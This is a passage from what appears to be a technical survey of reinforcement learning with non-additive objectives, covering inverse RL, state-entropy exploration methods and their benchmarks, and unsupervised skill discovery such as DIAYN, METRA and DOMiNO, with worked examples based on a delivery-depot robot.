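Matching the expert works whatever the expert's motive, as long as the environment stays the same. Inferring the motive is harder if the expert has a non-additive goal. In the depot example, the 70:30 driver is optimal in the ordinary sense only if both roads give the same reward. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning therefore recovers a reward that makes the driver look indifferent between the roads, even if the driver wants exactly a 70:30 split.

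Maximum-entropy inference does better because it assumes a specific non-additive goal, a fixed reward plus action entropy. It can still predict badly when circumstances change. Suppose a third road C opens, with the same features as B. With an advantage of 0.85 for A, the model predicts that the driver will take A on $2.33/4.33 \approx 54\%$ of days, but a driver who aims to take A on 70% of days will keep doing so.

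*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) studies this problem for experts who maximise a concave function $F$ of the occupancy measure. In its example, a ship's captain chooses between three ports with rewards of 10, 5 and 1, and there is a penalty of 100 for entering dangerous water. The ship goes exactly where it is steered, so a perfect captain would take the narrow path to the best port. This captain is overworked and prone to mistakes, and heads for the second-best port because the route there is safer. The paper models such limits as a penalty for departing from an effortless habit, measured by KL divergence. Under the true rewards, the captain's policy is not optimal in the ordinary sense, so ordinary inverse reinforcement learning rules out those rewards however many voyages are in the data.

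Their solution treats the expert as a large population of identical agents. Each agent receives a reward $R(s,a,d)$ that depends on the whole population's distribution $d$, which no single agent can change. Earlier work had shown that if $R(\cdot,\cdot,d) = \nabla F(d)$, the population is in equilibrium exactly when $d$ maximises $F$. This is the same changing reward as in the Frank-Wolfe method, but here each agent in the population receives it.

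Suppose every robot in a large fleet follows the depot owner's squared-distance goal, and 80% of trips use A. A trip on A then pays −0.2 and a trip on B pays 0.2, so any robot on A would gain by switching. At 70% both pay zero and no robot has a reason to change. Çelikok and colleagues measure the incentive to switch by the exploitability,

$$\max_d \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,R(s,a,d_E) - \sum_{s,a} d_E(s,a)\,R(s,a,d_E).$$

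At 80% this is $0.2 - (-0.12) = 0.32$, and at 70% it is zero. One can prove that a reward function explains the expert if and only if the exploitability at the expert's behaviour is zero. Inverse game theory is the task of finding an incentive scheme from observed equilibrium behaviour.

The result is theoretical, and inferring a reward in practice is difficult for two reasons. First, the reward now depends on an entire distribution, so it cannot be written as a table, and the designer has to choose a family of candidate functions. Second, the condition tests the reward only at the observed behaviour. For the 70:30 driver, squared distance, KL divergence and a reward of zero all satisfy it. To rule out the zero reward and tell the two measures apart, the designer would have to observe the driver somewhere with several roads, where the driver cannot achieve the target shares and the best compromise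 depends on the measure.

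## Spreading visits over many states by maximising entropy

Imitation needs an expert, but an owner who sends a robot into a new district may have no demonstrations and may not yet know what the robot will do there. A common goal is then for the robot to visit every state about equally often, so that it has some experience everywhere when a task arrives. Researchers pursue this goal by maximising the entropy of its state visits, but "maximum entropy" is also the name of a popular family of algorithms with a different goal.

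### Random actions do not spread visits

State entropy is always zero in the one-state depot, so we need a larger map. Suppose a road has 20 stops, and the depot is stop 1. At stops 1 to 19, one turning leads to the next stop and the other leads straight back to the depot. At stop 20, both turnings lead back to the depot.

A robot that turns at random spends half its time at the depot, a quarter at stop 2, an eighth at stop 3 and so on. In 100 steps it typically gets no further than stop 7 of 20. A robot that always drives on to the next stop visits all 20 equally often.

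| Policy | Action entropy | State entropy | Share of time at stop 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at random | 0.69 | 1.39 | About one in a million |
| Always drive on | 0 | 3.00 | One in 20 |

Each robot has the maximum of one entropy and does badly on the other.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds action entropy to the return. Its best-known algorithm is soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed for robots with continuous controls. The objective is

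$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big],$$

where the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth compared with reward. The algorithm estimates the value of the current policy from the soft Bellman equation,

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &= r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V(s'), \\
V(s) &= \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha \ln \pi(a\mid s)\big],
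\end{aligned}
$$

and then moves the policy towards probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. When the policy reaches them, $V(s)$ equals $\alpha\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, which for $\alpha = 1$ is the formula from maximum-entropy imitation.

A Bellman equation works for action entropy because the bonus in a state depends only on the policy's action probabilities in that state. For state entropy, the bonus is roughly $-\ln d(s)$, which depends on how the robot behaves in other states.

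Without any reward, the soft actor-critic objective is highest for the robot that turns at random. If the only reward is at stop 20, that robot needs about a million steps on average to find it. Action entropy is more useful when good alternatives are nearby. Haarnoja and colleagues note that the policy gives equal probability to equally attractive actions, so it can keep several modes in use. But the policy must be able to represent several modes. Their update minimises the KL divergence from the policy to the ideal probabilities, and if the policy is a single bell curve over actions, minimising the divergence in that direction tends to settle the curve on one peak.

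### A planner and a density estimator

Hazan and colleagues maximise state entropy directly, using the Frank-Wolfe steps described earlier. Their theory assumes two subroutines, called oracles. The planning oracle takes a reward and returns a nearly optimal policy. The density oracle takes a policy and estimates the share of time it spends in each state. Any good reinforcement learning algorithm can serve as the planning oracle, so the method needs no new way to train a policy.

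They build a mixture because the entropy of state visits is not concave in the policy's action probabilities. In the earlier example with two left or right turns, averaging the action probabilities of two policies that each have entropy 1.10 gives a policy with entropy 1.08.

For an objective whose gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ and never exceeds $B$, they prove that $\frac{10\beta}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{10B}{\varepsilon}$ rounds are enough for an error of $\varepsilon$. For the smoothed entropy, with $\ln(d(s)+\sigma)$ in place of $\ln d(s)$ and $\sigma = 0.05\,\varepsilon/S$ for $S$ states, the bound becomes

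$$\frac{400\,S}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{10\ln S}{\varepsilon},$$

the source of the 25 million rounds quoted earlier for 100 states.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the planner has to learn them. Hazan and colleagues adapt an older algorithm called $E^3$:

1. Call a state known once the agent has tried every action there at least $m$ times.
2. Build a model from the recorded transitions. In this model, an unknown state holds the agent forever and pays the largest possible reward.
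3. Find the best policy for the model. In unknown states, take the action tried least often.
4. Run this policy many times. If no run reaches an unknown state, keep it. Otherwise, update the records and return to step 2.

A policy from step 3 either earns nearly the best return or soon reaches an unknown state. The second outcome can happen only a limited number of times, because each such visit brings the state closer to being known. The records carry over from one round's reward to the next. Counting the density estimates too, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the whole method needs about

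$$\frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{S^3}{\varepsilon^6}$$

runs, where $A$ is the number of actions. For 100 states and an error of 0.1, the second term alone is $10^{12}$.

### Three proof-of-concept experiments

Hazan and colleagues also tried the method on three simulated control problems, using simple counts as the density oracle. They divided position and velocity into a 10 × 9 grid for MountainCar, where a car must rock its way out of a valley, and used an 8 × 8 grid for Pendulum. They planned with a basic policy gradient method, using 400 practice runs per round for MountainCar and 200 for Pendulum.

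Ant, a four-legged robot, has a 29-dimensional state, which is too large for a grid. The density estimate therefore used seven dimensions: the robot's two ground coordinates and a random projection of the other 27 numbers into 5. With 16 bins for each coordinate and 15 for each projected number, the grid still has about 194 million cells. Each estimate used 100,000 steps, so at least 99.9% of the cells were empty. The planner for Ant was soft actor-critic, which shows that the two kinds of entropy can work together. Action entropy helps to train each policy, while the changing reward spreads the visits.

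State entropy rose over the rounds in all three problems, and in Ant the policy mixture reached a growing number of distinct ground positions in the same amount of time. However, the experiments minimised the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the policy's state distribution, rather than using the entropy reward from the theorem. This makes a state's reward inversely proportional to its share of visits, which favours rare states more strongly than the entropy reward does.

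The only baseline took random actions, which can be a low standard, as the road with slip roads shows. *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli, 2020) repeated the comparison and added its own method, MEPOL. The table gives the entropy over a two-dimensional grid, the kind of measure that Hazan and colleagues used.

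| Method | MountainCar | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1.98 | 1.86 | 0.84 |
| Hazan and colleagues' mixture | 3.36 | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| MEPOL | 4.31 | 3.67 | 1.92 |

On Ant and Humanoid, the mixture barely beat random actions. This conflicts with the original results partly because Hazan and colleagues included all the samples collected during training, while the table covers one batch from the finished mixture. Mutti and colleagues also followed the original code in drawing a new policy from the mixture at every step, although the theorem applies when one policy is drawn at the start and used for the whole run. They report that using one policy per run did even worse.

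### Matching a chosen target

An even spread is not always desirable. A robot arm should not spend as much time knocking objects off a table as moving them around on it. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, let the designer choose a target distribution $p^*(s)$ and minimise the KL divergence from the policy's state distribution to it:

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\,\|\,p^*) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}[\ln p^*(s)] + H(d_\pi).$$

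The reward is $\ln p^*(s) - \ln d_\pi(s)$, which changes with the policy $\pi$. Without the second term, the robot would go to the state that the target $p^*$ favours most. If the target is uniform, the first term is constant and the goal is to maximise state entropy.

Suppose stop 20 is an unsafe bridge, and the owner gives it a target share of 0.1% and divides the rest equally among the other stops. For a robot that always drives on, the reward is −3.9 at stop 20 and 0.05 everywhere else. A robot that matches the target turns back on 98% of its visits to stop 19. A target share of zero for the bridge would make the divergence infinite for any policy that visits it.

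Lee and colleagues fit a density model to the states that all past policies visited, train the next policy on the resulting reward, and return the mixture of all the policies. This averaging may also explain why some rival methods explore well. Many of them reward an agent for reaching states that a learned model predicts badly. The policies from such training can together visit every state, but Lee and colleagues argue that no single one need explore well, because the reward fades as the model improves and each round has a deterministic solution.

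They tested the method on a simulated arm that moves a block and on a real three-fingered hand that turns a knob. On the hand, policies trained in simulation turned the knob further in both directions than soft actor-critic did, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.001. In a search for unknown goals, the method succeeded 20% more often than the next best method and matched its performance with a quarter as many episodes. Without averaging over past policies, it did no better than that method. But Mutti and colleagues could not get significantly better results from it than from random actions in their own tasks.

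### Entropy from nearest neighbours

Grids and density models both become unreliable as the number of dimensions grows. MEPOL avoids them by looking at how far apart the visited states are. Take $N$ visited states in $p$ dimensions, and let $V_i$ be the volume of the ball around state $x_i$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour. About $k/N$ of the visits fall in that ball, so the density near $x_i$ is roughly $k/(NV_i)$. Averaging minus its logarithm gives

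$$\hat H = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{k}{N V_i} + \ln k - \Psi(k).$$

The last two terms correct a known bias, and $\Psi$ is the digamma function. For $k = 4$ the correction is 0.13. If every distance between visited states doubles, the estimate rises by $p\ln 2$. The estimate also changes with the units of measurement, so only differences between estimates within one task are meaningful.

MEPOL trains a single policy by following the gradient of this estimate in small steps. For Ant, the estimate covered only the 7 dimensions of the state that describe the body's position and orientation. Mutti and colleagues say they left out the rest to make the behaviour easier to interpret. The method also worked on an artificial problem with 200 dimensions. They warn that the choice of distance can matter a great deal, especially for images. The length of the training runs also matters. On a map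 with four rooms, a policy trained on runs of 200 steps concentrated on places that were easy to reach and explored poorly when given more time.

Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, extended the approach to images. Their method, APT, trains an encoder that turns each image into a short vector $h$ and measures distances between those vectors. As *APS* (2021) writes it, the reward for reaching $h$ is

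$$r = \ln\Big(1 + \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert h - h^{(j)}\rVert^{n}\Big),$$

where the $h^{(j)}$ are its $k$ nearest neighbours and $n$ is the length of the vector. The 1 keeps the reward at zero, not minus infinity, when the neighbours coincide. After a long period of training without rewards, APT reached human-level scores on 12 Atari games.

APT takes the neighbours from a store of past experience, which means it needs fewer samples but changes the goal. Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025), in *SEMDICE*, point out that such a reward spreads out the stored data rather than the current policy's visits. In random environments with 20 states, a simplified version of this approach made the stored data almost uniform, while the state entropy of its current policy stayed well below the maximum. The reward therefore suits someone who wants a varied dataset but not someone who wants to keep the policy.

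SEMDICE searches over occupancy measures instead. It maximises

$$H(d) - \alpha\, D_f\big(d(s,a)\,\|\,d^D(s,a)\big)$$

subject to the flow equations, where $d^D$ is the distribution of the recorded data and $D_f$ is an $f$-divergence that keeps the answer near that data. Lagrange multipliers turn this into a single convex minimisation. In the 20-state environments it found the best policy even from data that a random policy had collected. A method that used only fresh samples needed a hundred times as many.

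### How many runs the guarantees need

Later theory has reduced the number of runs needed, at least for small tabular problems. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) converts earlier bounds to a common setting in which each run has $H$ steps and each step has its own transition probabilities. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Runs needed |
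|---|---|
| Hazan and colleagues, 2018 | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^3 + S^3/\varepsilon^6$ |
| TOC-UCRL2, 2019 | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2 + H^3S/\varepsilon^3$ |
| EntGame, 2023 | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2 + HSA/\varepsilon$ |
| RegEntGame, 2023 | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2 + H^8S^4A/\varepsilon$ |

EntGame is a game in which a forecaster predicts which states and actions the agent will visit, and the agent gets a larger reward for visits to which the forecaster gave a low probability. Each round needs only one run because the forecaster uses running counts, which don't require an accurate estimate of any single policy's distribution. RegEntGame adds an entropy bonus to speed up learning.

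RegEntGame has the smallest first term in the table, but its second term can be very large. For 100 states, 4 actions, runs of 100 steps and an error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give $4\times10^{14}$ runs for EntGame and $4\times10^{25}$ for RegEntGame. At these sizes, RegEntGame's first term is larger than its second only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $10^{-18}$.

The 2023 bounds also concern a slightly different goal, because Tiapkin and colleagues add up the entropy of the state and action at each time step. A robot that starts at the depot and always drives on is in a predictable place at every step, so it scores zero even though it covers the road perfectly. The robot that turns at random scores about 2.1 per step once its state distribution has settled. A designer who wants coverage within a run should check which entropy a guarantee applies to.

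For problems too large for a table, Lin and colleagues extend their rate of $1/\varepsilon^2$ to linear MDPs, which require a known short description of only the current state and action. Their estimate stores coefficients only for states that the agent has reached. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) avoids the work of sample runs by computing the policy with the highest long-run entropy over states and actions from a self-consistent update.

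### Does it help with later tasks?

The usual argument for an even spread is that it is the safest preparation for an unknown reward. *SEMDICE* (Lee et al.) reproduces a proof that measures the difficulty of adapting as the regret on the new task plus the KL divergence from the adapted state distribution to the pretrained one. The uniform distribution minimises this sum for the worst possible reward. On the road, if the new task is to be at stop 20, the divergence to the pretrained distribution is $\ln 20 = 3.0$ for the robot that always drives on and 13.9 for the one that turns at random. But the worst case may be the wrong standard, since an even spread wastes practice on distant stops if most deliveries are near the depot. The sum also doesn't measure how many training steps adapting takes.

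Lee and colleagues tested SEMDICE on 12 tasks with a simulated walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Each method trained for 2 million steps without rewards and then for 100,000 steps on one task, with 10 repetitions per task. SEMDICE adapted significantly better than earlier state-entropy methods and methods based on prediction error, but worse than CIC, which learns a set of distinct skills. The researchers suggest that CIC's learned representations explain its lead, but they did not test this.

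The results do not show that entropy caused the improvement. On the walker, SEMDICE reached high state entropy within 100,000 steps, but several other methods had matched it by the end of the 2 million steps. Any advantage over those methods on the later walker tasks must therefore come from something else.

The benefit of pretraining is clearest when rewards are very rare. Mutti and colleagues started an ordinary algorithm from either a MEPOL policy or a random one, on tasks that gave a reward only at the goal. With the MEPOL policy, it quickly learned tasks that were extremely hard to learn from scratch, such as getting an overturned Ant back on its feet. For two of the tasks, however, they had pretrained on spatial coordinates alone to suit the tasks. Policies pretrained on more features also did well on those two but learned more slowly.

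### Spreading over irrelevant differences

State entropy counts every difference between states, whether or not it matters. Suppose a screen at the depot shows one of 1,000 pictures at random each morning, and the robot's camera records the picture as part of its state. The map now has 1,019 states, 1,000 of which are at the depot. The policy with the highest entropy visits every state equally often, so the robot spends 98% of its time at the depot and drives off on one morning in a thousand. Its entropy is $\ln 1{,}019 = 6.93$, compared with 3.34 for a robot that always drives on.

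Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and it depends on how the noise enters the state. Lee and colleagues tested state marginal matching by putting a "noisy TV" at a junction of two corridors, where the result of each move was unpredictable. Agents rewarded for prediction errors lingered there, while agents maximising state entropy still spread their visits evenly. But this noise changed only where the agent went next and added no new states.

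The result is very different when the noise is part of the observation. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) compared seven exploration methods on grid mazes, with and without a random distractor that responded to the agent's actions. They counted how often each agent solved the maze without receiving a reward for it. In one maze without the distractor, APT succeeded about twice as often as their own method, CIG, and in another the two were about level. With the distractor, APT and the other methods that did not use an ensemble of models almost never succeeded, so APT's learned encoder evidently did not remove the noise.

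High coverage can therefore be a bad sign. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a similar test on a grid that noise had expanded to 371 states. PPO+RND, a novelty-seeking agent, covered 91% of them, while SGCRL, a goal-pursuing agent, covered 36%. PPO+RND spent two to four times as long in the noisy room. The noise lowered PPO+RND's success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for SGCRL.

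The problem lies in the objective, so better training does not remove it. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct a three-state example in which one action would reveal an unknown fact about how the environment works. Every policy that maximises state entropy instead goes to an uninformative random state and stays there. The informative action always leads to the same place, so it adds less entropy than random outcomes that keep changing.

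The designer can leave irrelevant features out of the entropy, as Mutti and colleagues did for Ant, but only by knowing in advance which features are irrelevant. CIG removes this need by training several models of the environment and rewarding the agent where their predictions differ. Given enough data, all the models predict the same average for pure noise, so a screen showing random images stops being rewarding. CIG also subtracts whatever earlier steps in a planned run would already have revealed. But the predictions also converge for ordinary places, so the reward fades once the agent has learned the map. CIG therefore suits an owner who wants the robot to learn a district rather than keep patrolling every stop equally often.

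## Training a set of distinct behaviours

A policy that visits every state equally often is still one behaviour. Suppose the depot robot tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between roads A and B. It uses both roads equally, but if a bridge on road A closes for a month, the owner can't set the robot to use only B. Two policies, "always A" and "always B", each used on half the runs, produce the same overall shares, and the owner can use only "always B" while the bridge is closed.

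Researchers call such policies skills. One neural network usually represents all of them by taking a label $z$ as an extra input. The agent draws a label at random at the start of a run and keeps it until the end, so the set of skills is a mixture policy.

### Rewarding states that reveal the label

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, train skills without any task reward. Their method, DIAYN, maximises the mutual information between the state $S$ and the label $Z$. This is the amount by which seeing the state reduces the entropy of the label:

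$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z).$$

If the robot tosses a fair coin under both labels, its road is independent of the label and the mutual information is zero. If label 1 means "always A" and label 2 means "always B", the label can be inferred from the road and the mutual information is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. The state entropy $H(S)$ is the same in both cases.

The full objective adds two terms about actions:

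$$
\begin{aligned}
F &= I(S;Z) + H(A \mid S) - I(A;Z \mid S) \\
&= H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S, Z).
\end{aligned}
$$

The subtracted term discourages skills that differ only in actions with no visible effect, such as how hard a robot arm grips a cup that doesn't move. In the second line, $H(Z)$ is constant because DIAYN gives every label the same probability, and the last term is the action entropy of each skill.

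The middle term requires the probability $p(z \mid s)$ of each label given the state, which is hard to compute. DIAYN trains a classifier $q(z \mid s)$ to estimate it. The average of $\ln q$ falls short of the average of $\ln p$ by a KL divergence, so using $q$ gives a lower bound on the objective. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a label $z$ and run the policy with that label.
2. Give each visited state the reward $\ln q(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)$.
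3. Improve the policy with soft actor-critic, which supplies the action-entropy bonus.
4. Train the classifier to guess the label from the state.

We now treat the two roads as two states. Suppose skill 1 takes A with probability $x$, skill 2 takes B with probability $x$, and the classifier is ideal.

| $x$ | Skill 1's reward on A | Skill 1's reward on B | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
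| 0.6 | 0.18 | −0.22 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.69 | Never visited | 0.69 |

At $x = 0.6$ the reward is already higher for A under skill 1 and for B under skill 2, so a small difference between the skills grows until they separate completely. At $x = 0.5$ both rewards are zero, so nothing pushes the skills apart, even though this is the worst possible arrangement. In practice the network's random starting weights break the tie.

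The action-entropy bonus needs a small weight $\alpha$. The objective here is $\ln 2 - (1-\alpha)H(x)$, where $H(x)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. At $\alpha = 1$ the $H(x)$ term vanishes, so every $x$ scores the same. Eysenbach and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.1$.

On larger maps the bonus makes skills spread out, because a skill that acts at random has to keep away from the others to remain recognisable. On a 10 × 10 grid with two skills, the mutual information is 0.69 whether each skill wanders evenly over its own half or sits in its own corner and keeps moving into the wall, since the label is clear in both cases. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the wandering skills score 0.82 and the skills in the corners score at most 0.76.

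### What the skills could do

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN on simulated robots. A two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. On each of two classic control problems, balancing a pole and driving a car out of a valley, several skills solved the task in different ways without receiving the task's reward. The four-legged Ant learned to walk in many curves but never in a straight line, so no skill scored above 1,000 on the usual forward-running reward. An Ant that does nothing scores about the same.

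"Diversity Is All You Need" measured diversity partly by scoring every skill on the task reward and looking at the spread. This can miss differences, since two skills may earn equal rewards in different ways. The paper also reported the effective number of skills, $e^{H(Z)}$, which is 50 when the agent draws 50 labels equally often. Letting the agent learn the label probabilities, as an earlier method does, reduced this number about tenfold, because labels that were already distinctive got most of the training. But the number depends only on how often each label is drawn, so it would still be 50 if all 50 skills were identical.

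The comparison with VIME, which trains a single policy with an exploration bonus, was more informative. VIME did poorly when scored on running, jumping and moving away from the start, while DIAYN had at least one skill that did well on each. The researchers also trained a controller to choose among the skills, holding each choice for 10 steps on a hurdle course for the half cheetah and for 100 steps on a route with five waypoints for the Ant. The controller outperformed VIME and two standard algorithms on both tasks. The Ant did better still when the classifier saw only its centre of mass, but the researchers then had to specify in advance which differences mattered.

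### The same quantity as in imitation

In adversarial imitation, the policy tries to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the expert's. In DIAYN, the policy helps the classifier. Zahavy and colleagues, in their work on convex MDPs, show that both methods use the same quantity. Let $d_z$ be the state distribution of skill $z$ and $\bar d = \sum_k p(k)\,d_k$ the pooled distribution. By Bayes' rule, $p(z \mid s) = p(z)\,d_z(s)/\bar d(s)$, so

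$$
\begin{aligned}
I(S;Z) &= \sum_z p(z) \sum_s d_z(s)\,\big[\ln p(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)\big] \\
&= \sum_z p(z) \sum_s d_z(s) \ln \frac{d_z(s)}{\bar d(s)} \\
&= \sum_z p(z)\, \mathrm{KL}(d_z \,\|\, \bar d).
\end{aligned}
$$

Mutual information is therefore the average KL divergence between each skill's occupancy and the pooled occupancy. With two equally likely labels, one for the learner and one for a fixed expert, this average is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises.

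The average is convex in the skills' occupancy measures, so imitation is a convex problem. Skill discovery maximises the average, so it loses the guarantees of convex reinforcement learning. For example, the gradient is zero at the tie at $x = 0.5$, but that point is a minimum. The changing reward still applies. Zahavy and colleagues show that the derivative of the average with respect to $d_z$ is $p(z)\,[\ln p(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)]$, which is DIAYN's reward up to a constant factor.

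### How many skills the objective can find

One might hope that enough labels would eventually produce a skill for every task. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this is false in general. They let the method choose any policies and any label probabilities, and show that:

- Every skill lies at a corner of the polytope of achievable state distributions, so it is optimal for some reward on states.
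- Every skill in use is equally far from the pooled distribution in KL divergence, and no other policy is farther away.
- With $|S|$ states there are at most $|S|$ distinct skills, apart from special cases in which too many corners are equally distant from the pooled distribution.

With 20 states and two actions there are up to $2^{20}$ corners, about a million, but normally no more than 20 skills.

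A small example shows how the objective can leave out a useful policy. Suppose a robot makes one trip on one of three roads and ends up at one of three places. The probabilities of reaching each place are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) on road 1, (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) on road 2 and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) on road 3. Mutual information is highest, at 0.31, when the skills are roads 1 and 2 with equal probability. Road 3's distribution is only 0.04 from their average, so road 3 gets probability zero, although it is the best road for reaching the third place. Adding a third label doesn't bring road 3 in when all labels must be equally likely, as in DIAYN, because using road 1 for two labels and road 2 for the third scores 0.28, while giving each label its own road scores 0.22.

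Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the average distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information is the best initial distribution for the worst possible reward. This result uses the previous section's measure of adaptation difficulty, which is regret plus a KL divergence.

This qualifies the earlier argument for spreading visits evenly. If a robot can stay in any state for as long as it likes, the best pooled distribution is uniform. But suppose a road has three stops, and the robot can only drive on to the next stop or return to the first. Its three basic policies are to stay at stop 1, alternate between stops 1 and 2, or go round all three. The best pooled distribution is about (0.72, 0.18, 0.11), with a worst case of 0.34. The worst case for a uniform distribution is $\ln 3 = 1.10$, because a robot that should stay at stop 1 would have to change its behaviour a lot.

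The theorem assumes that the agent can move directly from one state distribution to another. In real training, the agent adjusts the weights of a network and has to explore to find out what each change does, so the theorem is only a rough guide to how quickly an agent will adapt.

### Skills that barely differ

Mutual information stops increasing once the classifier can identify every label. Two robots a centimetre apart score as well as two robots in different towns if the classifier can read their positions exactly. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) traces this to the KL divergence, which ignores distances between states. It uses the Wasserstein distance instead and defines the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps from one to the other.

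Their method learns a function $\phi$ that turns each state into a short vector, and each label $z$ is a direction in the space of those vectors. The reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))\cdot z, \qquad \text{with } \lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s)\rVert \le 1 \text{ for neighbouring states.}$$

The rewards in a run add up to the total progress in direction $z$. Suppose two skills, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, move in opposite directions from the start along a long straight street. Each earns 1 if it moves one step and 50 if it moves 50 steps. DIAYN scores $\ln 2$ in both cases if its classifier is given only the final positions. Park and colleagues report that METRA was the first method to learn varied ways of moving from camera images, without task rewards, for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid.

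Later researchers largely accept this criticism. According to *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026), several groups have found that mutual-information skills are redundant or stay in a small region when the state has many dimensions. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) also builds on the Wasserstein approach. The alternative is to keep mutual information and reward coverage explicitly. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) maximises the form $H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$, which includes state entropy directly. The 2025 SEMDICE tests described in the previous section give this approach some support, because CIC, a method of this type, adapted to new tasks better than the pure state-entropy methods.

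The two approaches may also be more similar than they look, since *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes an analysis that explains METRA in terms of mutual information.

Distance in steps still doesn't reflect which differences a person cares about, so other recent methods add guidance. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) first trains its encoder on example motions, and *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) aims each skill at chosen parts of the state while limiting side effects on the rest. *UpSkill* (2026) applies mutual information to language models, where the behaviours are varied text answers.

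### Diversity with a floor on return

A skill can be distinctive because it is useless, like falling over. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, therefore look for policies that differ as much as possible while each earns at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best return:

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n} \text{Diversity}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_i) \ge \alpha J^\star \text{ for every } i.$$

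The first policy maximises only the task reward, and its return is the estimate of $J^\star$. Diversity depends on $\psi_i$, the average of policy $i$'s features, such as joint positions and velocities. Each policy $i$ gets the reward $\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi_i - \psi_j)$, where $j$ is its nearest neighbour in the set. Abbeel and Ng's method for imitating an expert uses the same reward with the opposite sign.

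In the depot, let a day on A earn 3 and a day on B earn 2, and set $\alpha = 0.9$. The first policy always takes A and earns 3, so the floor is 2.7. The second policy moves away from the first until it reaches the floor at $p = 0.7$. A third settles halfway between them, at $p = 0.85$, so a larger set has less room for variety. The third policy's position depends on each policy following only its own reward, because the sum of the squared distances to nearest neighbours would be higher if the third policy copied one of the others.

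The example also shows why a constraint works better here than a weighted sum of diversity and return. The weighted sum is a convex function of $p$, so its maximum is at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. As the weight on return rises, the second policy therefore jumps from always B to always A. Zahavy and colleagues saw similar jumps on a simulated walker. DOMiNO instead adjusts the weight during training, raising it for any policy whose return is below the floor.

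A second version lets the designer choose how far apart the policies should be. It multiplies the diversity reward by $1 - (\ell/\ell_0)^3$, where $\ell$ is the distance to the nearest policy and $\ell_0$ is the desired distance. The factor is 0.875 at half the desired distance, so the policies repel each other, and −0.73 at 1.2 times the desired distance, so they attract.

With ten policies and a floor of 90%, the walker learned to stand on both legs or on either one, to spread its legs and to stamp. The experimenters measured diversity as the distance from each policy to its nearest neighbour, averaged over the set. Lowering the floor increased this distance, as expected. They also changed the walker's body or surroundings, tried each policy ten times and kept the best one. After large changes, the best policy earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a single policy trained only on the task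 reward.

Each set of policies scored higher for diversity than the other on the features used to train it, but the differences were modest. Policies trained to differ in joint positions and velocities scored 1.21 on those features, compared with 1.01 for policies trained on features that the network had learned. On the learned features, the first set scored 2.14 and the second 2.35.

DOMiNO also maximises a convex function, so it has no convergence guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* shows that a designer can keep the problem convex by expressing diversity as a constraint that the average of some measurements must stay within a convex set. This works for a goal about the average of all runs, but it doesn't ensure that a set contains distinct policies.

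### Keeping the best solution in every cell

Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computation and stores its variety in a grid. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features of behaviour, and divides the range of each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

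1. Create some random solutions and put each in the cell that matches its features. If two fall in the same cell, keep the better one.
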